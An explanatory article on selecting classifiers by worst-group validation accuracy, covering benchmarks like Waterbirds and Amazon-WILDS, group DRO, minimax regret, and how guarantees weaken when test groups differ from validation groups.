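# Choosing models by worst-group validation accuracy, and how this overfits the validation groups

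## What does it mean to choose a model by its worst validation group?

In worst-group selection, a researcher trains many versions of a classifier, scores each one separately on several labelled subsets of held-out data, and keeps the version whose lowest score is highest. The rule is meant for classifiers that do well overall but fail on a particular kind of case, which may be more common in use than in training.

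The usual example is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. A group is a labelled subset of the data, here one combination of class (the bird type) and attribute (the background), so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The minority groups are waterbirds on land, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images, and landbirds on water, with 184.

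A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in the minority groups. The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in most of the training data but not in every group.

Trained classifiers do partly make this mistake. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average test accuracy. Its accuracy was 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The lowest figure, 72.6%, is the model's worst-group accuracy.

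The 97.3% is a weighted average, because the test images do not have the same mix of groups as the training images. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set to measure the rare groups properly, then weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions. Without that weighting, the same four accuracies average about 86%. Papers differ on which average they report, so average accuracies on Waterbirds are hard to compare. Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem, because it does not depend on how common each group is.

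### The objective and the procedure

Researchers divide their data three ways. The learning algorithm fits the model to the training set, the researcher compares models on the validation set, and the test set supplies a final score and should play no part in any choice. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

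$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how bad the model's prediction is. Every example has equal weight. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training examples, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

The alternative is to judge a model by its worst group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, write the objective as

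$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{g\in G_{\mathrm{val}}}\ l_g(\theta),\qquad l_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;f_\theta)\big]$$

$G_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the set of validation groups, $P_g$ is the distribution that the examples of group *g* come from, and $l_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss of the model $f_\theta$ on that group. The min-max objective is to find the model whose largest loss on any group in $G_{\mathrm{val}}$ is smallest. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $l_g$ is the error rate on group *g*, so minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising worst-group accuracy.

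In practice nobody searches over all possible θ at the selection stage. The minimum runs over a finite list of models that already exist, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Train the classifier many times with different configurations (learning rate, strength of regularisation, batch size, and whatever settings the training method adds).
2. Save checkpoints, meaning copies of the model at successive points in each training run. Every checkpoint is a candidate model.
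3. Run each candidate on a group-annotated validation set, in which every example carries a group label as well as a class label, and compute its accuracy on each group.
4. Take the lowest of these accuracies as the candidate's score.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest score, and measure that one on the test set.

The list of candidate models can be short or very long. For ERM on Waterbirds, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and regularisation strength and trained for up to 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Counting one checkpoint per epoch, that gives at most 900 candidates. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) drew 50 random configurations for each method, ran each one five times, and trained for 360 epochs, which gives 90,000 candidates per method on the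 same count.

Nearly everyone in this field uses some version of the procedure, including people whose training methods don't use group labels. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Neither step uses group labels, but Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues still set the number of epochs and the size of the extra weight by worst-group validation accuracy. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared about twenty methods, including plain ERM, and picked the best checkpoint for each in the same way.

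The 72.6% above is the score of a selected model, and other ways of selecting give different scores. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds to convergence, without selecting a checkpoint, and got 60.0% on the worst group with the same 97.3% average. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 62.6% for ERM, again with a 97.3% average. Idrissi and colleagues, who searched much more widely, reached 85.5%. The training setups also differ in other ways, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole spread. Still, a worst-group score for ERM means little unless we know how the model was selected.

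### What the validation groups stand in for

The researcher wants a model with high worst-group accuracy on the data it will later be used on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the min-max objective over validation groups a "common surrogate" for that goal, and it is a surrogate in two respects.

The validation groups stand in for the test groups. The maximum in the formula is taken over $G_{\mathrm{val}}$, but the final score depends on the groups in the test data. On Waterbirds, both sets contain the same four groups. In a collection of product reviews where each reviewer is a group, the test reviewers may all be new people. Group overlap is the extent to which the validation and test sets have the same groups with the same distributions. With full overlap, the min-max objective comes with a guarantee for any mixture of the groups. Otherwise, the researcher is relying on the test groups being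 similar to the validation groups.

The formula contains an expectation over $P_g$, which the researcher can only estimate from a finite number of examples from each group. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by about three quarters of a percentage point. The candidate with the highest measured worst-group accuracy may therefore not be the one with the highest true worst-group accuracy.

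Two quantities describe what can go wrong. Let $A(\theta)$ be a candidate's true worst-group accuracy, $\hat{A}(\theta)$ its worst-group accuracy on the validation sample, and $\hat{\theta}$ the candidate that the rule picks. Selection optimism is $\hat{A}(\hat{\theta})-A(\hat{\theta})$, the amount by which the winner's validation score exceeds its true accuracy. Selection regret is $\max_\theta A(\theta)-A(\hat{\theta})$, the true worst-group accuracy lost by picking the winner instead of the best candidate. Suppose the winner scores 90% on validation, its true worst-group accuracy is 86%, and the best candidate's is 87%. The optimism is then four points and the regret is one point. The score can be badly inflated even when the choice is nearly the best available, so it matters which quantity an experiment measures.

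Training on the min-max objective, rather than only selecting models with it, requires a further replacement. Accuracy changes in jumps as the parameters change, so gradient-based training uses a smooth loss instead, such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer). The group with the worst accuracy may not be the group with the worst loss. For example, suppose a model for a two-class problem gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every example in group A. Its accuracy there is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. In group B, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the examples and 0.05 on the rest, so its accuracy is 90% and its average loss is about 0.31. Group B has the worst accuracy even though group A has the higher loss.

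### Where the rule came from

The min-max form is older than its use with neural networks. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) specifies a set of distributions that the test data might follow and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them. The set is hard to choose. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but if the distance is large, the set includes implausible distributions, and training optimises the model for those.

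Group DRO uses prior knowledge to make the set smaller. It admits only mixtures of known groups, and since the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, the problem reduces to a maximum over groups. Earlier researchers had used this version for shifts in label frequencies and in data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks and to groups built around a spurious correlation. Their maximum runs over the *training* groups: the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model accordingly. (It needed strong regularisation to be of much use, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no worst training group left to improve.)

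The same paper also applies the idea to validation groups to choose settings. One setting, *C*, adds a penalty of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so a larger *C* makes training focus more on the small groups. On Waterbirds, with *C* = 0, validation accuracy was much lower for waterbirds on land than for the other groups. With *C* = 4, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. Worst-group validation accuracy was highest at *C* = 2, where the groups were about equally accurate. On the test set, tuning *C* raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Selecting by average accuracy would probably have kept *C* = 0.

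### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence about worst-group selection comes from five datasets. Besides Waterbirds they are:

- **CelebA**, photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found 47.2% accuracy on them under ERM.
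- **MultiNLI**, pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Contradictions in this dataset often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so the presence of a negation word is the spurious attribute.
- **CivilComments**, online comments that the model must label toxic or non-toxic. The groups combine the label with a mention of one of eight demographic identities. A comment can mention several, so the 16 groups overlap. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version, scores a model by its lowest true positive or true negative rate over the identities, which amounts to worst-group accuracy.
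- **Amazon-WILDS**, product reviews from which the model predicts a rating of one to five stars. Each reviewer is a group, and the validation and test reviewers are different people.

| Benchmark | Groups in the validation set | Validation examples | Smallest validation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 (bird × background) | 1,199 | 133 (waterbirds on land, and also waterbirds on water) |
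| CelebA | 4 (hair colour × gender) | 19,867 | 182 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | 6 (relation × negation) | 82,462 | 613 (entailment with negation) |
| CivilComments | 16, overlapping (label × identity) | 45,180 | about 165 (estimate) |
| Amazon-WILDS | 1,334 (reviewers) | 100,050 | 75 (every reviewer) |

The group counts for Waterbirds and CelebA come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and those for MultiNLI from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). The CivilComments figure is calculated from the 1,003 training examples that Park and colleagues list for the smallest of the 16 groups, given that the validation set is about a sixth the size of the training set. For Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues list 56 landbirds on water in their table of training groups. The bird and background labels there both appear to be swapped, since Sagawa and colleagues, who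 made the dataset, report 56 waterbirds on land.

A large validation set can still contain a very small group. CelebA has more than sixteen times as many validation images as Waterbirds, but its smallest group has only 49 more images than the smallest group in Waterbirds. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so the final score on CelebA is also a rough measurement. The smallest group is not always the worst one. On MultiNLI, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that ERM did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9% accuracy), while it reached 80.4% on the smallest group, entailment pairs with a negation word.

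Amazon-WILDS, by contrast, has 1,334 groups, and the minimum is the accuracy on one unusual reviewer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that an ERM model averaged 72.3% accuracy on the validation reviewers but only 6.3% on the worst one. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the benchmark's standard score as the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which was 54.7% for the same model.

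Waterbirds suits the selection rule better than most real data would. Sagawa and colleagues could make as many images of rare bird and background combinations as they had birds for, and they deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the validation set. They warn that tuning by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* uses a skewed validation set with the same total of 1,199 images, and its smallest group has 13.

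## Why should the worst validation group predict test performance?

The argument for worst-group selection starts from the fact that a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Suppose there are *m* validation groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the test data are a mixture of the same groups, in which group *g* makes up a share $q_g$. The shares are at least 0 and sum to 1. Let $R_g(\theta)$ be the model's risk on group *g*, which is another name for the expected loss $l_g(\theta)$ in the min-max objective. Every test example comes from one of the groups, so the risk on the test distribution is

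$$R_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,R_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{g}R_g(\theta)$$

Average test accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of groups. If a model is 87% accurate on its worst group, it will be at least 87% accurate on the test distribution. Average validation accuracy doesn't provide this lower bound, because it is computed for only one mix of groups.

The bound is also tight, meaning that no lower bound on risk would hold for every mix. The possible lists of shares form a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. Each corner stands for test data that come entirely from one group. For a fixed model, risk is a linear function of the shares, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. Writing $\Delta_m$ for the simplex,

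$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,R_g(\theta)=\max_{g}R_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues use this step to turn the worst mixture into a maximum over groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) applies it in reverse. It starts with worst-group accuracy and replaces the choice of a worst group with a choice of weights, which a training algorithm can adjust gradually.

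The min-max model has the best guarantee when the group proportions in the test data are unknown. Any other model does at least as badly on its worst group, and the test data might come mostly from that group. But the min-max model may not be the best one for the actual test proportions.

### A worked example

Take two hypothetical models on the four Waterbirds groups:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
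| Landbirds on land | 99% | 94% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98% | 93% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 88% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72% | 87% |
| Worst group | 70% | 87% |
| Average, proportions 45/45/5/5 | 95.75% | 92.9% |
| Average, equal proportions | 84.75% | 90.5% |

Model A seems to rely partly on the background. If the test data resemble the training data, with 5% in each minority group, A is better by almost three points. If all the groups are equally common, B is better by almost six points. The models tie when the two minority groups are equally common and together make up about 23% of the test data. Worst-group selection picks B without using any of these proportions.

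Choosing A is riskier than choosing B. Depending on the mix of groups, A's average accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 99%, while B's stays between 87% and 94%. Real models behave like A too. The average accuracy of ERM on Waterbirds fell sharply when the minority groups counted for more.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation needs the following:

- Every test group is also a validation group. The maximum says nothing about a group that it leaves out.
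- Each group has the same distribution in both sets. If the test photographs of waterbirds on land were all taken at night, the group would keep its name but the model's risk on it would change.
- Only the proportions of the groups differ between validation and test. This follows from the first two conditions.
- The researcher knows each $R_g$ exactly, instead of estimating it from a finite sample.
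- The test score is an average over examples. The area under the ROC curve, for instance, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It compares examples across groups, so it can be lower on a mixture than on any of the groups separately.

When all of this holds, each group's accuracy is the same in validation and test, so the candidate with the highest worst-group validation accuracy also has the highest worst-group test accuracy. Selection optimism and selection regret are therefore both zero.

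Waterbirds comes close to meeting the conditions on groups and distributions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that these conditions often fail elsewhere, particularly when the test groups are new. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) weakens them by allowing for uncertainty about each group's distribution as well as about the group proportions. But selecting by worst-group validation accuracy can lead to a poor choice of model even when every assumption holds.

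### Over-caution when the proportions are roughly known

The guarantee covers every mixture of the groups, including a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land. Usually we know enough about the test data to rule out some mixtures. Suppose past data suggest that the two minority groups will together make up between 5% and 20% of the test data, in equal parts. Model A is then better than B throughout that range, by 0.7 to 3.9 points, but worst-group selection still picks B. The set of all mixtures is narrower than the sets that other forms of DRO use, but it can still be too broad.

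The rule can even pick a model that nobody who knew the proportions would want. Suppose there are two groups and three candidates:

- Model C scores 95% on the first group and 55% on the second.
- Model D scores 55% on the first group and 95% on the second.
- Model E scores 70% on both.

Worst-group selection picks E. Yet for any proportions, the better of C and D averages at least 75%, so E is never the best choice once the proportions are known. (Tossing a coin between C and D for each input would give an expected 75% on both groups and beat E on worst-group accuracy too. The usual procedure keeps a single model, so it never considers this.)

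If the proportions are known exactly, the obvious remedy is to weight the group accuracies by them and select on the result. If they are known only roughly, there is a middle way. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, consider test data that follow a reference distribution except for a share ε, which could come from anywhere in a bounded region. The worst-case loss is then (1 − ε) times the average loss under the reference distribution plus ε times the largest loss in the region. Their largest loss is over individual data points, but the same algebra works for groups. If $q^0$ is the expected mix and $a_g$ is the accuracy on group *g*, the score to maximise is

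$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{g}q^0_g\,a_g+\varepsilon\,\min_g a_g$$

Setting ε to 0 gives selection by average accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives worst-group selection. With an expected mix of 45/45/5/5, model A is selected until ε reaches about 14%. A researcher who prefers B is in effect assuming that more than about 14% of the test data could come from any group. Debating that assumption seems more useful than debating whether to be cautious in general, though someone still has to choose ε.

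None of this counts against the rule if the aim is fairness. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues equate worst-group accuracy with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off do. By that criterion, a 30% error rate for one group of people is objectionable even if the group is known to be small. The objection that the rule is too cautious applies when the aim is high average accuracy under an uncertain mix of groups.

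### A group that no model can predict well

The second problem is that groups differ in how predictable they are, and it remains even if the proportions could be anything. If 30% of the labels in one group of a two-class problem are wrong at random, no model can be expected to score above 70% there. That group may be the worst for every serious candidate, and the comparison then depends on small differences in the candidates' accuracy on it.

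Let $f_k$ be the candidate with the lowest risk on the noisy group *k*. If $f_k$ also has its highest risk on that group, then it is a min-max choice, because its largest risk is $R_k(f_k)$ and every other candidate has at least that much risk on group *k*. This is true even if another candidate is far better on all the other groups. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive this condition for linear regression in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*. When the condition holds, group DRO returns the coefficients that fit the noisy group alone.

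In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example of predicting a single number. In the first group, the outcome is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and the only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

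| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The min-max objective selects 0.6 because its worst-group loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29. This lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 but raises it on the steady group by 0.21. At least 0.25 of the noisy group's loss is unavoidable, because even predicting the true mean of 0.5 would give that much.

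### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang's reply is to subtract the loss that no model could avoid. The regret of a model on a group is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group. Minimax regret then replaces the min-max objective with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \big[R_g(\theta)-R_g^{*}\big],\qquad R_g^{*}=\min_{\theta'}R_g(\theta')$$

This differs from selection regret. In the example, $R_g^*$ is 0.04 for the steady group and 0.26 for the noisy one. Predicting 0.3 gives a largest regret of 0.03, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.21, so 0.3 is the minimax-regret choice.

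The mixture argument also holds for regret, which is a model's loss minus the best achievable loss. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves for squared error that the largest regret over all mixtures equals the largest regret over the groups. The best achievable loss on a mixture is a minimum of linear functions of the group shares, so it is concave. Subtracting it from the model's own loss, which is linear, leaves a convex function, and a convex function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is a single group. A model whose loss is within 0.03 of the best on every group is therefore within 0.03 of the best on every mixture, though the best model may differ for each group or mixture. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy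 by trial and error. There, a policy is nearly optimal under every distribution of environments if and only if it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.

The two objectives also give different guarantees for the easy groups. Agarwal and Zhang compare them on groups whose outcomes have the same mean but different variances. With minimax regret, the bound on each group's loss is that group's own variance plus a term for sampling error. With the min-max objective, the bound for every group uses the variance of the noisiest group instead. The two bounds differ little if the groups are about equally noisy.

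To test how much this matters in practice, Mo and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 1,000 examples each, increased the differences in noise between groups in steps, and measured the largest regret across 10,000 new groups. Group DRO's regret rose substantially, while that of minimax regret and ordinary pooled training barely changed. They also used records of 41,799 kidney transplant patients at 100 US centres to predict the time until the transplant failed or the patient died. On the original records, all the methods had similar worst-centre regret, with pooled training slightly ahead. Group DRO fell behind only after they added artificial noise to the outcomes at one centre.

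So the failure is real, but it may occur only when noise differs more between centres than it did here. Measuring success by worst-centre regret also favours the method that minimises that regret. These were linear models predicting a number, so the results are only suggestive for image and text classifiers.

### Estimating the best achievable loss

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows $R_g^*$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, describe a direct approach:

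1. Train a separate model on each group.
2. Estimate that model's loss on fresh examples from the group.
3. Subtract the estimate from the loss of the shared model, and train the shared model to minimise the largest difference.

With *m* groups and *T* examples per group at each step, this takes 3*mT* examples. The separate models are imperfect, which biases the estimates, but the bias shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that runs the steps together. Their proofs assume convex risks, which neural networks don't have. Needing this much data from every group is also a problem, because min-max methods are mostly used where some groups are small. For example, Amazon-WILDS has 75 reviews from each validation reviewer, which are probably too few to show how well any model could predict that reviewer's ratings.

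For selection, it takes less work to use the best score that any candidate achieves on the group. This standard can be too low or too high. If every candidate has failed to learn the group, the best score is poor, and a failure that better training could fix looks like unavoidable noise. If one candidate does extremely well on a single group and badly elsewhere, it sets a standard that no balanced model can meet.

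Agarwal and Zhang give an example of the second kind, with three models and two groups. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, model B has 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has slightly more than 0.5 (say 0.51) and 0.4. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks B. The min-max objective picks C, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret would also pick C if A were removed from the list. A candidate that nobody would use can therefore change which of the others is chosen, and a search over hundreds of checkpoints is likely to include some that do well on one group and badly on another.

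Minimax regret has a further limitation when groups combine a class with an attribute. Every example in such a group has the same label, so a model that always predicts that label makes no errors on it. If $R_g^*$ is the minimum over all models the network could represent, it is zero for every group, and minimax regret is the same as the min-max objective. This holds even when the labels are noisy. If a fifth of the CelebA images labelled as blond men actually showed men with dark hair, a good classifier would score about 80% on the group, and minimax regret would not adjust for the other 20 points. Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments all define their groups this way. Of the five benchmarks, only Amazon-WILDS has groups with mixed labels, where subtracting the best achievable loss could change the choice of model.

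## What if the test groups differ from the validation groups?

The mixture bound applies when the test data contain only groups from the validation set and each group has the same distribution in both. Test data often violate one of these conditions, and how much of the guarantee remains depends on the violation.

### How much of the guarantee survives

If a model is 87% accurate on its worst validation group, and only the group proportions change at test time, its average test accuracy is still at least 87%.

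A group can also keep its name while its contents change, as in the earlier example of waterbirds photographed at night. The guaranteed accuracy then falls by as much as the group's distribution has shifted. We can measure this shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. If no group has shifted by more than 0.05, the model's test accuracy is at least 82%.

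Hidden subgroups can cause the same problem even if each kind of photograph looks the same as before. Suppose birds in flight make up 10% of the validation photographs of waterbirds on land. A model that gets every flying bird wrong and 96.7% of the others right still has 87% accuracy on the group. If most of the group's test photographs show flying birds, the model will fail on most of the group. In general, a subgroup that makes up a share π of its group can have an error rate as high as the group's error rate divided by π. With a group error rate of 13%, a subgroup that makes up half the group has an error rate of at most 26%, but one that makes up less than 13% of the group could have an error rate of 100%.

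*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows how this limits reweighting. It starts with eight underlying subgroups of very unequal size and examines how close to equal their shares can become when only the labelled groups are reweighted. Every example in a labelled group gets the same weight, so if a group combines a common subgroup with a rare one, no choice of weights will change their relative proportions. The mixture bound has the same limit, because it covers only reweightings of the labelled groups.

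Some test groups may be missing from the validation set. If they make up a share ρ of the test data, the model could be wrong on all of it, so its average accuracy is at least (1 − ρ) × 87%, or 78.3% when ρ is 10%. There is no guarantee for worst-group test accuracy, however small ρ is, because the worst group may be one of the missing ones.

Better training may not help much when the test groups are new. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, some of which have test groups that are absent from the training data. Rebalancing the data used to train a network's final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations, but lowered it by 0.4 points on datasets dominated by new groups. These groups were missing from training as well as validation, which makes the task harder than choosing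 a model when groups are missing only from validation.

If the validation and test sets share no groups, ρ is 1 and (1 − ρ) × 87% is zero. The researcher then has to rely on the new groups being similar to the old ones. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it, distinguishes new people doing a familiar kind of task from an entirely new kind of task. To test the second, *REVELIO* removed one kind of task from both training and model selection. When that task was driving, the area under the ROC curve was 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. New Amazon reviewers are more like new people doing a familiar task.

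### A bound for any test distribution

All of these cases fit one inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta)\ +\ \min_{q\in\Delta_m}\mathrm{TV}\Big(P_{\mathrm{test}},\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g P_g\Big)$$

Here TV is total variation distance and $P_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the test distribution. The last term is the distance from the test distribution to the nearest mixture of validation groups. The proof has two steps:

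1. By the mixture bound, the model's risk on the nearest mixture is at most its risk on the worst group.
2. Going from that mixture to the test distribution means moving some probability from one set of examples to another, and the amount moved is the total variation distance. Each unit of probability moved can raise the expected loss by at most 1, which happens when it goes from examples with loss 0 to examples with loss 1.

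The distance is zero when only the proportions change. When the groups' names stay the same but their contents change, it is at most the average movement of the groups, weighted by their test shares. When groups are missing, it is at most ρ. For ρ = 10%, the inequality then gives 77%, slightly worse than the 78.3% from the direct calculation. When there are no shared groups, the distance can be as high as 1, at which point the inequality guarantees nothing.

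The distance to the test distribution does not depend on the model, so worst-group selection still picks the candidate with the best guarantee, even if nobody knows that distance. But a shift of 0.05 can raise one model's accuracy by 5 points and lower another's by 5. It can therefore reverse a lead of up to 10 points, and serious candidates often differ by less than that.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that if two candidates disagree on even one input, no rule that lacks test data can pick the most accurate candidate for every possible test distribution. Suppose the test data consist only of that input. Either candidate's answer could be the correct label, which would make the other candidate always wrong, and the validation data would be the same in both cases. Selection may still be useful in practice, but any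 argument for a particular rule has to assume something about how the test data relate to the validation data.

### Why the distance is rarely measurable

The bound is hard to use because the distance depends on the test distribution, which the researcher usually can't sample from when choosing a model. A researcher with plenty of labelled test data wouldn't need the bound, because they could measure each candidate's accuracy on the test distribution directly. Unlabelled test inputs are easier to get, but they don't show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. For instance, new reviewers might write the same sentences as the old ones but give one star fewer.

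Labelled samples from both distributions would still not be enough to measure the distance between them for images or text. Two samples of photographs will almost never share a photograph, so comparing frequencies directly gives a distance of 1 even when both samples come from the same distribution. It is better to train a second classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it is right a fraction *a* of the time on new examples, half from each distribution, the true distance is at least 2*a* − 1. This is only a lower limit, because a better classifier might find more differences, and the bound needs an upper limit.

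Total variation also counts differences that have no effect on the model. If every test photograph carried a faint watermark and no validation photograph did, the distance would be 1, even though the model's accuracy might not change.

Theorists have tried other distances, and each brings its own requirements:

- The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) presents a bound that counts only differences that the chosen type of classifier could detect. It assumes that inputs and labels are related in the same way everywhere. It also includes the error of the best single model for both the test data and the nearest mixture, and estimating this error takes test labels.
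- Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend guarantees for mixtures to arbitrary test distributions. Their measure, Rényi divergence, depends on the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to each example. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) applies it to the set of all mixtures, as the inequality above does with total variation. But as *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) notes, the test data must not contain anything that the known sources could never produce. A truly new group will often violate this. (These papers also study combinations of several predictors, not the choice of one.)
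- *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) starts with a bound based on L¹ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. It treats this as a practical limitation and switches to a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. The switch needs extra smoothness conditions, which adding a little random noise can meet.

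*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) points out that a new distribution is more likely to lie within the range of the sources' mixtures when the sources are more varied. This suggests that a researcher who can't measure how far the test groups are from the validation groups may still be able to reduce that distance by collecting validation data from more kinds of places or people.

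### Treating the groups as random draws

We can reason about new groups without measuring any distance if we assume that the validation and test groups are random draws from the same population of groups. When each group is a reviewer, this is often more plausible than assuming that the same reviewers will appear again.

Suppose there are *m* validation groups and *m*′ test groups, with equally many examples in each, and that somebody fixed the model before looking at any of them. The lowest of the *m* + *m*′ accuracies is then equally likely to belong to any group. Ignoring ties, the chance that it belongs to a test group is

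$$\frac{m'}{m+m'}$$

Amazon-WILDS has 1,334 validation reviewers and 1,334 test reviewers, so the chance that the worst test reviewer has lower accuracy than the worst validation reviewer is one half. With *m* validation groups and *m*′ test groups, the expected number of test groups that do worse than the worst validation group is *m*′/(*m* + 1), which is about one reviewer for Amazon-WILDS. With only four validation groups, a single new group has a one in five chance of being worse than all of them. The calculation doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be one point or fifty.

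Selecting the model by its worst validation group can make its worst-group accuracy higher on the validation groups than on the test groups, because part of its success may be luck that won't carry over. As an extreme case, suppose there are *K* equally good candidates, their accuracies on the groups are independent of each other, and there are as many test groups as validation groups (*m* = *m*′). The chosen model's lowest validation accuracy is the highest of *K* minimums, but its lowest test accuracy is a new minimum that played no part in the selection. The chance that the test minimum is lower is *K*/(*K* + 1), which is 50% with one candidate and 90% with nine. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult reviewers, which would bring the chance back towards 50%.

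### What happened with new reviewers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how ordinary ERM models do on familiar reviewers (those who also have reviews in the training set) and new reviewers (those who don't) in three collections of reviews. In each case, the validation and test sets contain different people. The table gives average accuracy, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, and accuracy on the worst reviewer.

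| Reviewers | Validation: average / 10th percentile / worst | Test: average / 10th percentile / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, familiar | 75.7% / 58.7% / 24.0% | 74.7% / 57.3% / 24.0% |
| Amazon, new | 72.3% / 54.7% / 6.3% | 71.9% / 53.3% / 12.0% |
| IMDB, familiar | 64.7% / 46.7% / 26.7% | 65.4% / 48.0% / 20.0% |
| IMDB, new | 62.6% / 43.1% / 15.6% | 63.2% / 42.9% / 15.0% |
| Yelp, familiar | 65.2% / 54.9% / 41.0% | 64.0% / 55.9% / 26.9% |
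| Yelp, new | 64.5% / 54.0% / 34.0% | 63.0% / 52.0% / 18.0% |

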